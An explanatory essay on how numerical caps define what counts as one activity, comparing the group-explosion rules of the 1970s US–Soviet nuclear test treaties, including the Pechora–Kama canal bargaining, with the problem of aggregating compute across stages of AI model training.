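# Defining the unit under a cap: group nuclear explosions and the aggregation of AI training compute

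## Two caps that need a definition of "one"

A numerical cap forbids an activity above a stated quantity. Every such cap needs an aggregation rule to determine which separate activities count together toward the limit. If that rule is missing or loose, a person can stay under the cap by splitting one large activity into several small ones, which bank regulators call structuring. The United States and the Soviet Union had to deal with this problem in the 1970s, when they limited the size of underground nuclear explosions. Any proposal to cap the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model faces the same problem.

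Suppose the law limits each nuclear explosion to the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, and a state sets off ten explosives underground at the same instant, each with the energy of 100,000 tons. Each explosion is below the limit, but their total is more than six times the limit. Did the state break the law?

Suppose next that a law caps a training run at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a company trains one AI model in four stages. The largest stage takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. All four together take about 1.28 × 10²⁵, which is 28 per cent over the cap. Did the company break the law?

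The treaties of the 1970s contain an answer for the explosions, though not a plain yes or no. There is no accepted answer for the model, largely because a "training run" is much less definite than an explosion.

### Yield and the two nuclear treaties

An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton (kt) is 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton (Mt) is 1,000 kt. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), or Threshold Test Ban Treaty, bars the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kt. Article III exempts explosions for peaceful purposes, such as engineering projects, and refers them to a separate agreement.

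That exception needed a limit of its own, because a state could have tested a large warhead and called it a peaceful explosion. The technology of a nuclear device is essentially the same for either purpose, according to a 1976 US government fact sheet, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), or Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, therefore sets the same limit of 150 kt on each individual explosion outside the test sites. Location determines which treaty applies. An underground nuclear explosion at a listed test site counts as a weapon test, whatever its aim, and one anywhere else falls under the 1976 treaty. Both treaties entered into force only on 11 December 1990, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes*.

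The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty treats the ten explosions as a "group explosion" if they are close enough together in time and distance. A group's aggregate yield, meaning the sum of the yields of all its explosions, may not exceed 1,500 kt. It may exceed 150 kt only if the other country can identify each explosion and determine its yield. Ten explosions of 100 kt add up to 1,000 kt, so outside the test sites they are lawful if the other country can identify and measure each one.

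The proviso exists because seismic instruments far from the site register only the total yield of a group, as the 1976 fact sheet explained. A total of 1,000 kt could come from ten explosions of 100 kt or from one of 910 kt and nine of 10 kt, and the instruments could not distinguish between them. The 910 kt explosion would be the kind of test that both treaties are meant to prevent.

The result changes at a test site, where a 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty treats explosions within a much narrower window as a single test and adds up their yields. If the ten explosions fit that window, they count as one test of 1,000 kt, which is a clear breach. If the state instead spreads them widely enough across open country, they don't count as a group, and no limit applies to their total yield, even though it is still 1,000 kt.

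### Weights and the ways of training them

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The weights remain when training stops, so a later stage of training can start from them. Technical papers often call the weights "parameters" and give a model's size as its number of parameters.

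Researchers measure the work of training an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The total number of operations, usually called "training compute", doesn't depend on the speed of the machine.

Most terms for kinds of training have agreed meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines pretraining as the initial and most compute-intensive stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Continued pretraining resumes the same kind of training from the finished weights on new data, often to add a language or a subject. Fine-tuning trains the model on additional data, normally far less than pretraining used, to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure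 rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others, and training adjusts the weights accordingly.

Three further techniques draw on work done outside the model's own training run. Synthetic-data generation produces artificial training material, today often using another model. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Merging combines the weights of separately trained models into one model, for instance by averaging them, and itself takes almost no computation.

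The training stages have no sharp boundaries. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) describes a developer that trains in three stages and calls the first two pretraining and the last one fine-tuning, and it concludes that the label "is simply a choice". A cap on pretraining alone would therefore let the developer decide how much of the training the cap covers.

### Counting the operations

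Two estimates are in general use for a dense model, one in which every weight takes part in processing every token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the reasoning behind both:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Generating text requires only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a change in each weight would alter the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains. Training therefore takes about six operations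 per weight for each token, so a model can generate a trillion tokens with about a third of the compute needed to train it on them.

The company in the example has a dense model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters. With token counts chosen for the illustration, its four stages look like this:

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
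| Continued pretraining | 6 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 50 billion | 6 × 10¹¹ | 0.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 trillion | 10 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Sum | | | 12.83 × 10²⁴ |

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must first write the text it trains on. The accounting here follows *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and includes one forward pass to write the text, another through a reference model used for comparison (here of the same size), and the usual six operations per weight for the update.

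Pretraining and continued pretraining alone use 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. Without continued pretraining, the other three stages total 9.23 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under it. The company's case therefore depends on whether the second batch of data belonged to the same run as the first, which no formula can determine.

The formulas also leave out the operations that a language model uses to compare each token with the tokens before it, known as attention. The number of these operations grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases the simple formula's count by a fraction roughly equal to the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the width of the model (the number of values it carries for each token). They worked with texts of 1,024 tokens and could neglect it. For a model with a width of 8,192, the addition is about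 1 per cent at that length and 8 per cent at 8,192 tokens. At 131,072 tokens it is 133 per cent, so the simple formula misses more than half of the operations.

A law that sets a compute threshold would also have to prescribe how to count compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found no standardised method across different model designs. It recommended that developers report two figures, one calculated from the model and its data and one from the hardware, so that a regulator can check one against the other.

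### Caps and reporting thresholds

The law in the example is a cap, which makes the activity illegal above a set number. The compute figures in current AI laws appear to be reporting thresholds, which leave the activity legal but attach duties to it. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as the imagined cap, 10²⁵ FLOP, but a general-purpose model above it is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (*AI Act Documents*). The provider must then notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure (European Commission, *General FAQ*), but it may continue training.

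The nuclear treaties contain both mechanisms. Under the protocol to the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, a state that plans an explosion above 35 kt must give notice at least 180 days before it begins to put the explosive in place. Above 50 kt, the other country may measure the yield on site. The prohibition on individual explosions begins at 150 kt.

The difference matters for aggregation because a reporting threshold can tolerate a rougher count than a cap can. Erben and colleagues argue that classification by compute need not be perfect under the AI Act, since the Act provides another way to classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. A developer that overcounts its compute also does no more than file an unnecessary notification. Under a cap, overcounting could force the developer to abandon a model after spending most of the money on it, and undercounting would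 allow what the law forbids. A cap also gives developers a stronger incentive to split up their training runs. Definitions that work well enough for reporting may therefore fail when legislators copy them into a prohibition.

### Four choices in every aggregation rule

The drafter of an aggregation rule has to decide what to add, what links the pieces, what period the sum covers, and whose activity counts. If the rule leaves any of these unstated, the omission usually favours someone who splits their activity to stay under the cap.

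For explosions, the quantity to add was clearly yield, but for training compute the drafter must decide which stages count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave three reasons for counting only pretraining. The known relationships between compute and performance were based on pretraining compute, fine-tuning added little to the total, and downstream developers fine-tuned the same model so often that measuring it all was impractical. They noted one exception to the second reason, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice the compute of its pretraining. That second reason has held up least well, because Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. Erben and colleagues prefer to count, by default,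 all computation that contributes directly to changes in the weights, with specific exclusions.

Explosions count as a group when they are close together in time and distance. These criteria are of little use for grouping a model's training computation, since a developer can pause it for a month or move it to another continent and then continue from the same weights. A rule that traced only the weights would connect these stages, but it would omit the teacher model's training in distillation, because the student model is trained on the teacher's outputs and need not reuse any of its weights.

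The nuclear treaties add explosions together only over a period of seconds and set no annual total, so a state may set off 100 kt today and another 100 kt next week. Model training has no natural pause like the gap between explosions. Developers keep fine-tuning models after release, and capabilities accumulate over successive rounds, as Bengio and colleagues describe. If compute is added up indefinitely, routine updates will push any model that stays in service long enough over the cap, but if the count ends after a few months, a developer can stay under the cap by delaying further training until then.

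Lastly, a cap has to specify the actor it applies to. Each nuclear treaty binds a state for everything under its jurisdiction or control, so two Soviet ministries could not have claimed separate allowances for the same group of explosions. AI development has no equally natural unit, because different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a model's training. If one company does the pretraining in the table and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company downloads them and does the continued pretraining, neither company has used 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total compute used to train the resulting model exceeds that amount.

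## The Soviet canal plan and the bargaining over a group limit

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty allows group explosions with a total yield of up to 1,500 kt, largely because the Soviet Union wanted to dig a canal with nuclear explosives. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke 1996), a history from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, reports that Soviet negotiators repeatedly cited the canal as the reason for permitting total yields well above 150 kt. The two governments settled on 1,500 kt after about eighteen months of bargaining, in which they traded the limit on a group's total yield against the limit on each explosion.

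### Digging a trench with a row of charges

A nuclear charge exploded at a suitable depth throws the ground above it outward and leaves a crater. If it is buried much deeper, it only raises a mound, as the Soviet test Crystal did in 1974 with 1.7 kt at 98 metres. The size of the crater and the best depth of burial both grow roughly as the 3.4th root of the yield, so a charge ten times as powerful digs a crater only about twice as wide and twice as deep.

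Several charges fired at once in a line can leave one long trench. The United States tried this in 1968 with Buggy, a row of five 1.1 kt charges about 46 metres apart in basalt. Later that year Soviet scientists fired a single 0.24 kt charge at a depth of 35 metres (Tel'kem-1), then three of the same size at the same depth, in a row 40 metres apart (Tel'kem-2). Tel'kem-2 left a trench 142 metres long, 60 to 70 metres wide and 16 metres deep. That was 20 to 30 per cent narrower and about a quarter shallower than they had expected from the single shot, though Nordyke found it consistent with Buggy after allowing for the different rock.

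A row of charges spaced about 1.2 to 1.3 times their burial depth apart digs a trench roughly as wide and deep as the crater from one such charge, according to Nordyke (1979), in *Estimates of the Nuclear Design Requirement for the Pechora-Kama Canal Project*. Closer spacing makes the trench wider and deeper, so smaller charges can do the same work. This gain comes from neighbouring explosions acting on the same ground together, so engineers would lose it if they fired the charges one at a time. Each new explosion would also throw rock back into the crater beside it. Canal builders therefore wanted group explosions, which the negotiators called salvos.

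### The Pechora–Kama Canal

The level of the Caspian Sea had been falling for about 35 years, partly because of the climate and partly because towns and farms were drawing water from the Volga and Kama rivers. Soviet water agencies proposed to make up the loss with water from the Pechora, which flows north to the Arctic. A 112 km canal would carry the water to the Kama, and from there it would flow down the Volga to the Caspian. Scientists in the Soviet programme of peaceful explosions offered to excavate the central 65 km, where the route crosses higher ground, with nuclear charges. They estimated that this would cut the cost of the canal to between a third and a half of that of ordinary construction.

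In 1970 Oleg Kedrovskiy, the programme's chief scientist, gave the most widely quoted figures. The nuclear section would have a cross-section of 5,000 square metres and need about 250 charges at depths of 150 to 285 metres. Engineers would fire them in groups of up to 20, with a total yield of 3 Mt per group. In private, Soviet officials put the individual yields at 40 to 500 kt and the total for the canal at 36 Mt. On those figures, the average charge would have been about 144 kt, and the excavation would have taken about a dozen group explosions.

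The plan later shrank. Soviet reports gave a smaller cross-section of 3,000 square metres, and by 1977 private remarks suggested 2,000 square metres and a nuclear section of 53 km.

### The Taiga test

The Soviet planning agency approved the canal in the autumn of 1969, but the engineers were worried about the ground. The northern 30 km of the nuclear section ran through sandstone and similar rock, like the rock at the test site, but much of the southern 35 km was waterlogged river sediment, where the canal's slopes might not hold.

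The Taiga experiment tested the southern ground on 23 March 1971. Three charges of 15 kt each, buried about 127 metres deep and some 165 metres apart, exploded simultaneously. They left a trench about 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, almost 50 per cent larger than expected but only 10 to 15 metres deep. The wet walls had slumped to a slope of 8 to 10 degrees. The crater is now a lake of about 600 by 300 metres. *Improvement of GT Classification of Soviet PNEs* (Mackey, Fujita and Bergman, 2017) locates it on satellite images.

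Taiga succeeded as a demonstration of row charges, since its three explosions made one continuous trench, but it failed as a canal. Nordyke judged that nuclear excavation was probably unsuitable for the southern part of the route, which was more than half of the section in question. Soviet scientists were more hopeful, and in January 1975 they presented the results at an international meeting and restated their plan to go ahead.

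### How large the charges had to be

The central technical question in the negotiations became whether the canal needed explosions above 150 kt. Nordyke published an estimate in 1979, three years after the treaty was signed. The Soviets had released little more than a profile of the route and a typical cross-section of the trench, so he tried three methods.

The first worked backwards from the depths at which the Soviet profile placed the charges. He assumed a fixed relation between depth and yield:

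depth in metres ≈ 43 × (yield in kt)^(1/3.4)

A depth of 167 metres then implies a charge of 100 kt, and 285 metres implies 600 kt. With a spacing of 1.3 times the depth, the profile gives 223 charges with a total yield of 70 Mt. The number of charges is close to Kedrovskiy's 250, but the total yield is nearly twice the 36 Mt that Soviet officials had mentioned. Changing the constant from 43 to 50 lowers the total to 44 Mt. As Nordyke acknowledged, this method checks only whether the Soviet figures are consistent with one another, not what the canal required.

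His second method began with the terrain. A crater must reach below the planned water level, so the charge has to be larger where the land is higher. The highest point on the route is about 56 metres above that level. Going by US tests, a 150 kt charge in dry, hard rock digs a trench about 105 metres deep and 360 metres wide. Where the land is 60 metres above the water level, such a trench would hold water 45 metres deep, with a usable cross-section of about 5,000 square metres. Even the largest of the three Soviet designs therefore needed no charge above 150 kt, and much smaller charges would be enough for most of the route.

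In the third method, Nordyke allowed for slumping by assuming, as in the Soviet cross-section, that the walls collapse to a stable angle and leave a triangular trench. The trench's depth is half the crater's width times the tangent of that angle. For a 150 kt charge in soft, wet rock, the depth is about 86 metres if the walls settle at 22 degrees, but only about 43 metres at 11 degrees. A trench 43 metres deep can't carry water through land 56 metres above the water level, so weak ground needs far larger charges.

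For the original cross-section of 5,000 square metres, the second and third methods give these results (the totals for the second are sums of the charges he listed):

| Assumption about the ground | Charges | Total yield | Largest charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, hard rock | 391 | 23 Mt | 150 kt |
| Wet, soft rock | 363 | 22 Mt | 150 kt |
| Walls slump to 22 degrees | 325 | 29 Mt | 300 kt |
| Walls slump to 11 degrees | 211 | 95 Mt | 2,000 kt |

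Nordyke concluded that, under most assumptions, charges of 150 kt or less could dig the canal. In the 22-degree case only 11 of the 325 charges exceed that size, and none do if the cross-section is 2,000 square metres. He expected slopes flatter than 20 to 25 degrees only in the weakest materials. But the walls at Taiga had settled at 8 to 10 degrees, flatter than his worst case. His conclusion is sound for the rocky part of the route but doubtful for any stretch like the Taiga site.

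He also suspected that the Soviets had planned larger charges than the terrain required, because fewer and larger explosions would cost less and release less radioactivity. If he was right, a limit of 150 kt would have made the canal more expensive without ruling it out.

The group limit, by contrast, determined how long a trench one salvo could open. At Nordyke's spacing for soft rock, each 150 kt charge opens about 244 metres of canal. A group limit of 500 kt allows three such charges, which open about 700 metres. A limit of 1,500 kt allows ten, which open about 2.4 km. Kedrovskiy's 3 Mt groups would have opened nearly 5 km each.

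### The bargaining from 1974 to 1976

During the talks on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, the Soviet Union argued that peaceful explosions away from the test sites should be exempt from the weapons limit or have a separate limit of 400 to 600 kt, high enough for the canal. The United States wanted the same limit for peaceful explosions and weapons tests. The question was still unsettled when talks on the separate agreement opened in Moscow that October. The table gives the two sides' positions on excavation explosions, in kilotons.

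| Date | US, each explosion | US, group | Soviet, each explosion | Soviet, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | no proposal yet | no proposal yet | no limit | no limit |
| March 1975 | figure to be agreed | 500 | 500, with a few above | no limit |
| June 1975 | 150, approved but held back | 1,000, approved but held back | 500 preferred | no limit, as in March |
| Late 1975 | 150 | in dispute | 150, with three exceptions a year | in dispute |
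| March 1976 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Treaty of May 1976 | 150 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,500 |

The Soviet delegation initially wanted no limits on yield or number, but it told the Americans, without committing itself, that groups below 1,000 kt would meet most excavation needs and that few single explosions would have to exceed 150 kt, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Kedrovskiy's figure in 1970 was 3 Mt, and the Soviet request in 1976 was for 2,000 kt. These differences suggest that the Soviet figures were not based on a fixed engineering requirement.

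In the second round, which ended in March 1975, the United States proposed a definite limit on the salvo and left the limit on each excavation explosion open. The Soviets did the reverse, although they hinted at flexibility on the salvo. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 77350 From the Department of State* (1975) also contains an early version of the treaty's condition for large groups. For contained explosions, which stay underground and leave no crater, the Soviets accepted a limit of 150 kt for a single shot and proposed letting a group exceed that limit if the other side could measure each explosion. The Americans agreed to consider this, and in June President Ford approved the exception for contained groups of up to 500 kt.

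Washington settled on an exchange that same month. Kissinger (1975), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, told Ford that the Soviets wanted single explosions of several hundred kilotons for the canal, preferably 500 kt. He proposed to offer them, in private, a group limit of one megaton, twice the existing US figure, if they would accept a limit of 150 kt on each device. The United States cared more about the limit on each device because it guarded against disguised weapon tests. If the Soviets held out, he was willing to accept 250 kt per explosion with stricter verification.

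Ford approved the exchange in principle. Under the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 297* (1975), the United States would also drop its demand for a limit on how much energy each excavation device could draw from fission (the splitting of heavy atoms). That meant giving up the right to drill for melted rock to check the limit. The delegation was to hold back these substantial concessions until Washington gave permission.

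By the end of October 1975, the Soviet delegation had reduced its request to three explosions a year above 150 kt, with verification to be worked out case by case in a joint commission. That would have given the United States an effective veto. Around the same time, Igor Morokhov, the head of the delegation, told an American official in London that the entire canal could be dug within 150 kt per explosion and that the Soviets would need no exceptions for at least three years. He said this in a private conversation, and it reached the White House second-hand, in *Memorandum From John Marcum of the National Security Council Staff*. His claim is still plausible, because he was a leading advocate of peaceful explosions with every reason to protect the project, and Nordyke's later calculations largely support it.

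By March 1976 the Soviets had dropped the exceptions. Scowcroft (1976), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, called this a major concession and argued that Moscow needed something tangible in return. The U.S. position was a group limit of 1,000 kt, and the Soviet position was 2,000 kt. A higher group limit was the only available concession that Soviet negotiators could easily explain to their superiors.

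US agencies disagreed about how high a group limit to accept. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the weapons laboratories, first concluded that 2,000 kt would be acceptable and then recommended 1,500 kt. The Department of Defense preferred to offer 1,250 kt first and go no higher than 1,500 kt. The security argument for a lower figure was that uncertainty in measuring a larger salvo could hide a larger secret explosion. That argument favours a low limit but doesn't by itself explain the choice of 1,500 kt, which is the midpoint between the two positions. The agencies also settled on a midpoint for the group yield above which the United States could install seismometers at the site. The United States had asked for 300 kt and the Soviets for 700 kt, and the agencies chose 500 kt. There may still be a technical case for the 1,500 kt limit, because the government has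 withheld nine lines of the memorandum at that point.

The United States wanted another concession in return for the extra 500 kt. Its laboratories had found fault with a provisional agreement on where to place the cable for measuring each explosion's yield, so the delegation had to reopen the subject. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 321* (1976) therefore told the negotiators to ask for 1,000 kt first and to go as high as 1,500 kt only if the Soviets agreed to negotiate a better rule for the cable. The United States was thus offering the higher limit in exchange for both Soviet acceptance of 150 kt per explosion and a more accurate way to check it. The parties signed the treaty in May with a limit of 1,500 kt.

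The order of these concessions matters to anyone who wants to borrow the rule. The United States relaxed the limit on a group's total yield only after it had secured the limit on each individual explosion, which served the treaty's purpose.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

Throughout these talks, the Americans believed that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 already prohibited the canal. The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, including a peaceful one, that causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that conducts it, however small the amount. An explosion that digs a crater releases part of its radioactivity into the air.

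Earlier Soviet tests had shown the difficulty. Chagan, a 140 kt cratering explosion in 1965, released about 20 per cent of its radioactive products into the atmosphere, and the United States and Japan detected radioactivity from it over Japan. For Taiga, which used three 15 kt charges, the Soviets chose explosives that produced up to ten times less radioactive material from fission. Several countries detected that test as well, and the United States and Sweden protested. A canal requiring several hundred charges would very probably have led to protests too.

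The treaty's wording left some room for argument. The Russian text refers to radioactive fallout where the English refers to debris, so it would appear to permit gases to drift across a border. Nordyke doubted that even this reading would have allowed the canal. The US Atomic Energy Commission also interpreted the treaty leniently, considering a cratering test lawful unless enough debris crossed the border to show that it came from a recent test. But its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Senate when it considered the treaty that a new canal across Central America would be impossible without renegotiation.

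The Soviets sought a shared interpretation of the 1963 treaty in technical meetings with the United States that began in 1969. They hoped to replace a standard based on detecting any debris with guidelines based on radiation safety. The meetings didn't settle the matter. In February 1975 Morokhov said over lunch that excavation explosions would pose no radioactivity hazard and must comply with the treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 2091 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1975). He didn't explain how the explosions for a large canal could comply.

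US officials saw no need to solve the problem for him. Kissinger advised Ford that major excavation would require amending the 1963 treaty and that Congress was unlikely to agree to this. Before the talks opened, he had called the conflict "a Soviet problem", according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*. This may have made it easier for Washington to grant a generous group limit, since it didn't expect the largest project that would use the limit to go ahead lawfully. The limit still mattered for groups of contained explosions, which release little or no radioactivity and so don't face the same treaty obstacle.

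### What became of the canal and the allowance

According to Nordyke, Soviet interest in the canal had already weakened by the time of the signing, but the evidence is mixed. Two months earlier, Scowcroft had reported that the Soviets had a salvo of four charges, with a combined yield of less than 100 kt, ready along the route. They appear never to have fired it, and all their peaceful explosions after December 1974 were contained.

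Opposition to diverting the northern rivers grew among Soviet academics and officials in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They worried about how moving so much Arctic water south would affect the environment and climate, an objection that applied whether or not the state used nuclear explosives to dig the canal. By the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned the diversion plans, including nuclear excavation.

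The group allowance remained in the treaty after the project for which the Soviets had demanded it ended, but neither country used it. Both agreed to observe the 1976 treaty's limits while awaiting ratification, and neither carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to trigger its on-site provisions, which under the original terms began at an aggregate yield of 150 kt. No group under the treaty has therefore had a total yield above the limit on a single explosion, as the allowance permits, let alone one near 1,500 kt.

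The Soviet programme ended in 1989 with a moratorium on nuclear testing, after 122 peaceful explosions. *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) notes that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Russia and the United States signed in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. The treaty makes no allowance for group explosions.

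## Time and distance windows in the two nuclear treaties

The 1,500 kt limit applies to a "group explosion", so its effect depends on which explosions belong to the same group. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* sets two conditions for a group. No more than five seconds may pass between one explosion and the next. It must also be possible to connect all the burial points with straight lines that each join two of the points and are no longer than 40 km.

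### Groups built from links

Both conditions limit the gaps between explosions, and neither limits the group's total length or duration. Suppose a state buries ten 150 kt explosives in a row, 40 km apart, and fires them in order, five seconds apart. With nine gaps, the row is 360 km long and the firing takes 45 seconds. Every gap is within the limits, so the ten explosions form one group with an aggregate yield of 1,500 kt. Some summaries of the treaty wrongly give 40 km as the maximum length of the whole group. That reading would split the row into several groups, each with its own allowance of 1,500 kt.

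The row could be far longer with smaller explosions. A hundred explosions of 15 kt also total 1,500 kt, and at the same spacing they would form one group almost 4,000 km long that takes more than eight minutes to fire.

One explosion can also link others into a group. Two simultaneous explosions 80 km apart are not a group, but a third halfway between them, however small, makes all three a group.

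An explosion can't belong to two separate groups, because its links would join them into one larger group. A state also can't count twelve linked explosions as two groups of six, because the limit covers "any group explosion" and the twelve together are a group explosion.

### The fixed window for weapon tests

The 1974 *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* limits the yield of a weapon test but does not define a test. Its 1990 protocol defines one as either a single explosion at a test site, or two or more explosions there within a circle 2 km across and within a total period of 0.1 second. The yield of a test is the sum of the yields of all its explosions.

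The circle and the tenth of a second apply to the whole set, so a test can't be extended by adding explosions that are close only to the previous one, as a peaceful group can. The drawback is that tests can overlap. If three simultaneous 60 kt explosions lie in a straight line with 1.5 km between neighbours, a circle 2 km across can contain the first and second, or the second and third, but not all three. The middle explosion therefore belongs to two possible tests of 120 kt, each under the limit, although the three explosions total 180 kt. A rule that linked neighbouring explosions would have added up all three.

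The limit on total yield is also stricter at a test site. The combined yield must stay within the same 150 kt limit as a single explosion, so a state gains no extra yield by using several explosives at once. A peaceful group may total ten times as much.

Two explosions of 100 kt, less than 2 km apart, show how the definitions work in practice:

| Time between the explosions | At a test site | Outside the test sites |
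|---|---|---|
| 0.05 second | One test of 200 kt, which breaks the limit | One group of 200 kt, lawful only if the other country can identify and measure each explosion |
| 1 second | Two tests of 100 kt, lawful only with agreed verification | The same group |
| 3 seconds | Two tests of 100 kt, with no need for a special agreement | The same group |
| 6 seconds | Two tests of 100 kt, with no need for a special agreement | Two separate explosions of 100 kt |

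If the two explosions at the test site are one second apart, they are too far apart to count as one test, but another rule in the 1990 protocol applies. A country may conduct two tests with planned yields above 35 kt less than two seconds apart only if both countries agree on verification measures. This rule doesn't add the yields together. It also has no distance condition, so as worded it covers tests at two different sites. If the explosions are three seconds apart, their timing requires no agreement, though each is still large enough for the other country to measure on site.

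The protocol requires a much longer gap around a reference test. No other test may take place within 15 minutes before or after it unless the countries agree otherwise. A reference test has a standard layout, and the other country measures it on site to check its seismic estimates for a test with an unusual layout.

### What distant seismometers can separate

The Department of State explained the reason for the peaceful-explosions treaty's definition of a group explosion in a briefing paper for NATO allies, shortly before the two countries signed the treaty. The explosions in a group are so close in time and distance that seismometers thousands of kilometres away cannot reliably distinguish them and measure the yield of each.

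Those instruments rely mainly on P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that seismologists can estimate an explosion's location from the times its P-wave arrives at several stations. If a second explosion follows within a few seconds, its P-wave reaches a station while the instrument is still recording the first.

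Distance matters because it can offset a delay between explosions. At stations several thousand kilometres away, P-waves move across the surface at very roughly 12 to 24 km per second, so the signal from an explosion 40 km closer to the station takes about two or three seconds less to arrive. If the closer explosion goes off five seconds after the more distant one, the two signals may arrive only two or three seconds apart. Neither the treaty nor the briefing paper derives the figures of five seconds and 40 km, but this calculation suggests why the drafters needed limits on both time and distance.

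The strength of a seismic signal does not reliably indicate how many explosions produced it. Nordyke compared the seismic magnitudes of 102 contained Soviet peaceful explosions with their official yields and found a standard error of about 0.29 magnitude units, or a factor of about 2.5 in yield. He attributed the scatter to differences in depth and rock. On both formulas he plotted, doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only 0.2 to 0.3 units. Analysts at a distant station could therefore easily mistake two equal explosions for one with the same total yield, or for one with half that yield in rock that transmits the shock better.

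Nordyke's records contain an example on each side of the line. In October 1982 the Soviet Union set off four explosions near Astrakhan, five minutes apart. Seismologists recorded a separate magnitude for each, three of 5.2 and one of 5.4. Russian sources gave one yield of 13.5 kt and three of 8.5 kt, and Nordyke used the magnitudes to help work out that the last explosion was the largest.

Nordyke's list records an October 1979 explosion at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, as a single event with a magnitude of 5.8. A 1996 Russian publication reported that there were two explosions, one below 20 kt and one above, with a total yield of 33 kt. Nordyke thought this supported the possibility that some of the large explosions at Azgir were weapon tests that the Soviet Union had moved from its test site at Semipalatinsk. He doesn't give the interval between the two explosions, which weakens the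 example, but it still shows that a published list can record two explosions as one for years.

The treaty's definition covers more than the seismic reason requires. In the row of ten explosions, distant stations should easily distinguish the first from the last, which is 360 km away and 45 seconds later, but they might not be able to separate either one from its neighbour. To keep every inseparable pair together, a drafter has to put the whole row in one group. The alternative is to cut the row at an arbitrary point.

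The treaties also set different limits on the time between linked explosions. The special verification rule for weapon tests covers gaps of up to two seconds, while peaceful explosions remain linked at gaps of up to five. One likely reason is geology. The protocol on peaceful explosions notes that they take place "under various geological conditions", whereas explosions at a test site can be compared with earlier ones in similar ground.

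### Twelve explosions and the purpose of the aggregate limit

Twelve explosions of 150 kt total 1,800 kt, which breaks the limit if they form one group. If the state instead fires six together, waits six seconds and fires the other six, they are two groups of 900 kt each under the treaty's text, and both are within the yield limits. The state has then released more energy in six seconds than the lawful row of ten releases in 45 seconds.

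Under the 1990 protocol, however, no group may exceed 150 kt unless the two countries agree on specific procedures for identifying and measuring each explosion, so the other country could block either half by refusing to agree.

The state could avoid that obstacle by firing all twelve explosives one at a time, six seconds apart. The series would last 66 seconds and contain no group. Each explosion would have to stay within 150 kt and serve a peaceful purpose, but no limit would apply to the total. The treaty's articles do not forbid a state from choosing the interval for this reason. The other country could raise the matter in the treaty's Joint Consultative Commission. The articles allow the commission to consider situations that seem ambiguous, but they give it no power to redefine a group.

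Under the original 1976 terms, such a series would also have avoided most of the on-site verification. The Department of State described an "unqualified right" to measure each explosion in a group above 150 kt. For an explosion between 100 and 150 kt, observers could attend only if both countries agreed they were needed, and they would have checked the geology without measuring the yield. The 1990 protocol removed most of this advantage, because its right to measure on site above 50 kt covers single explosions as well as groups.

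The aggregate limit therefore doesn't restrict how much energy a state may release in a day, or even in a minute. Its purpose has more to do with preventing concealment, since the concern in both the negotiations and the briefing paper was that a large group of explosions could hide an undeclared one.

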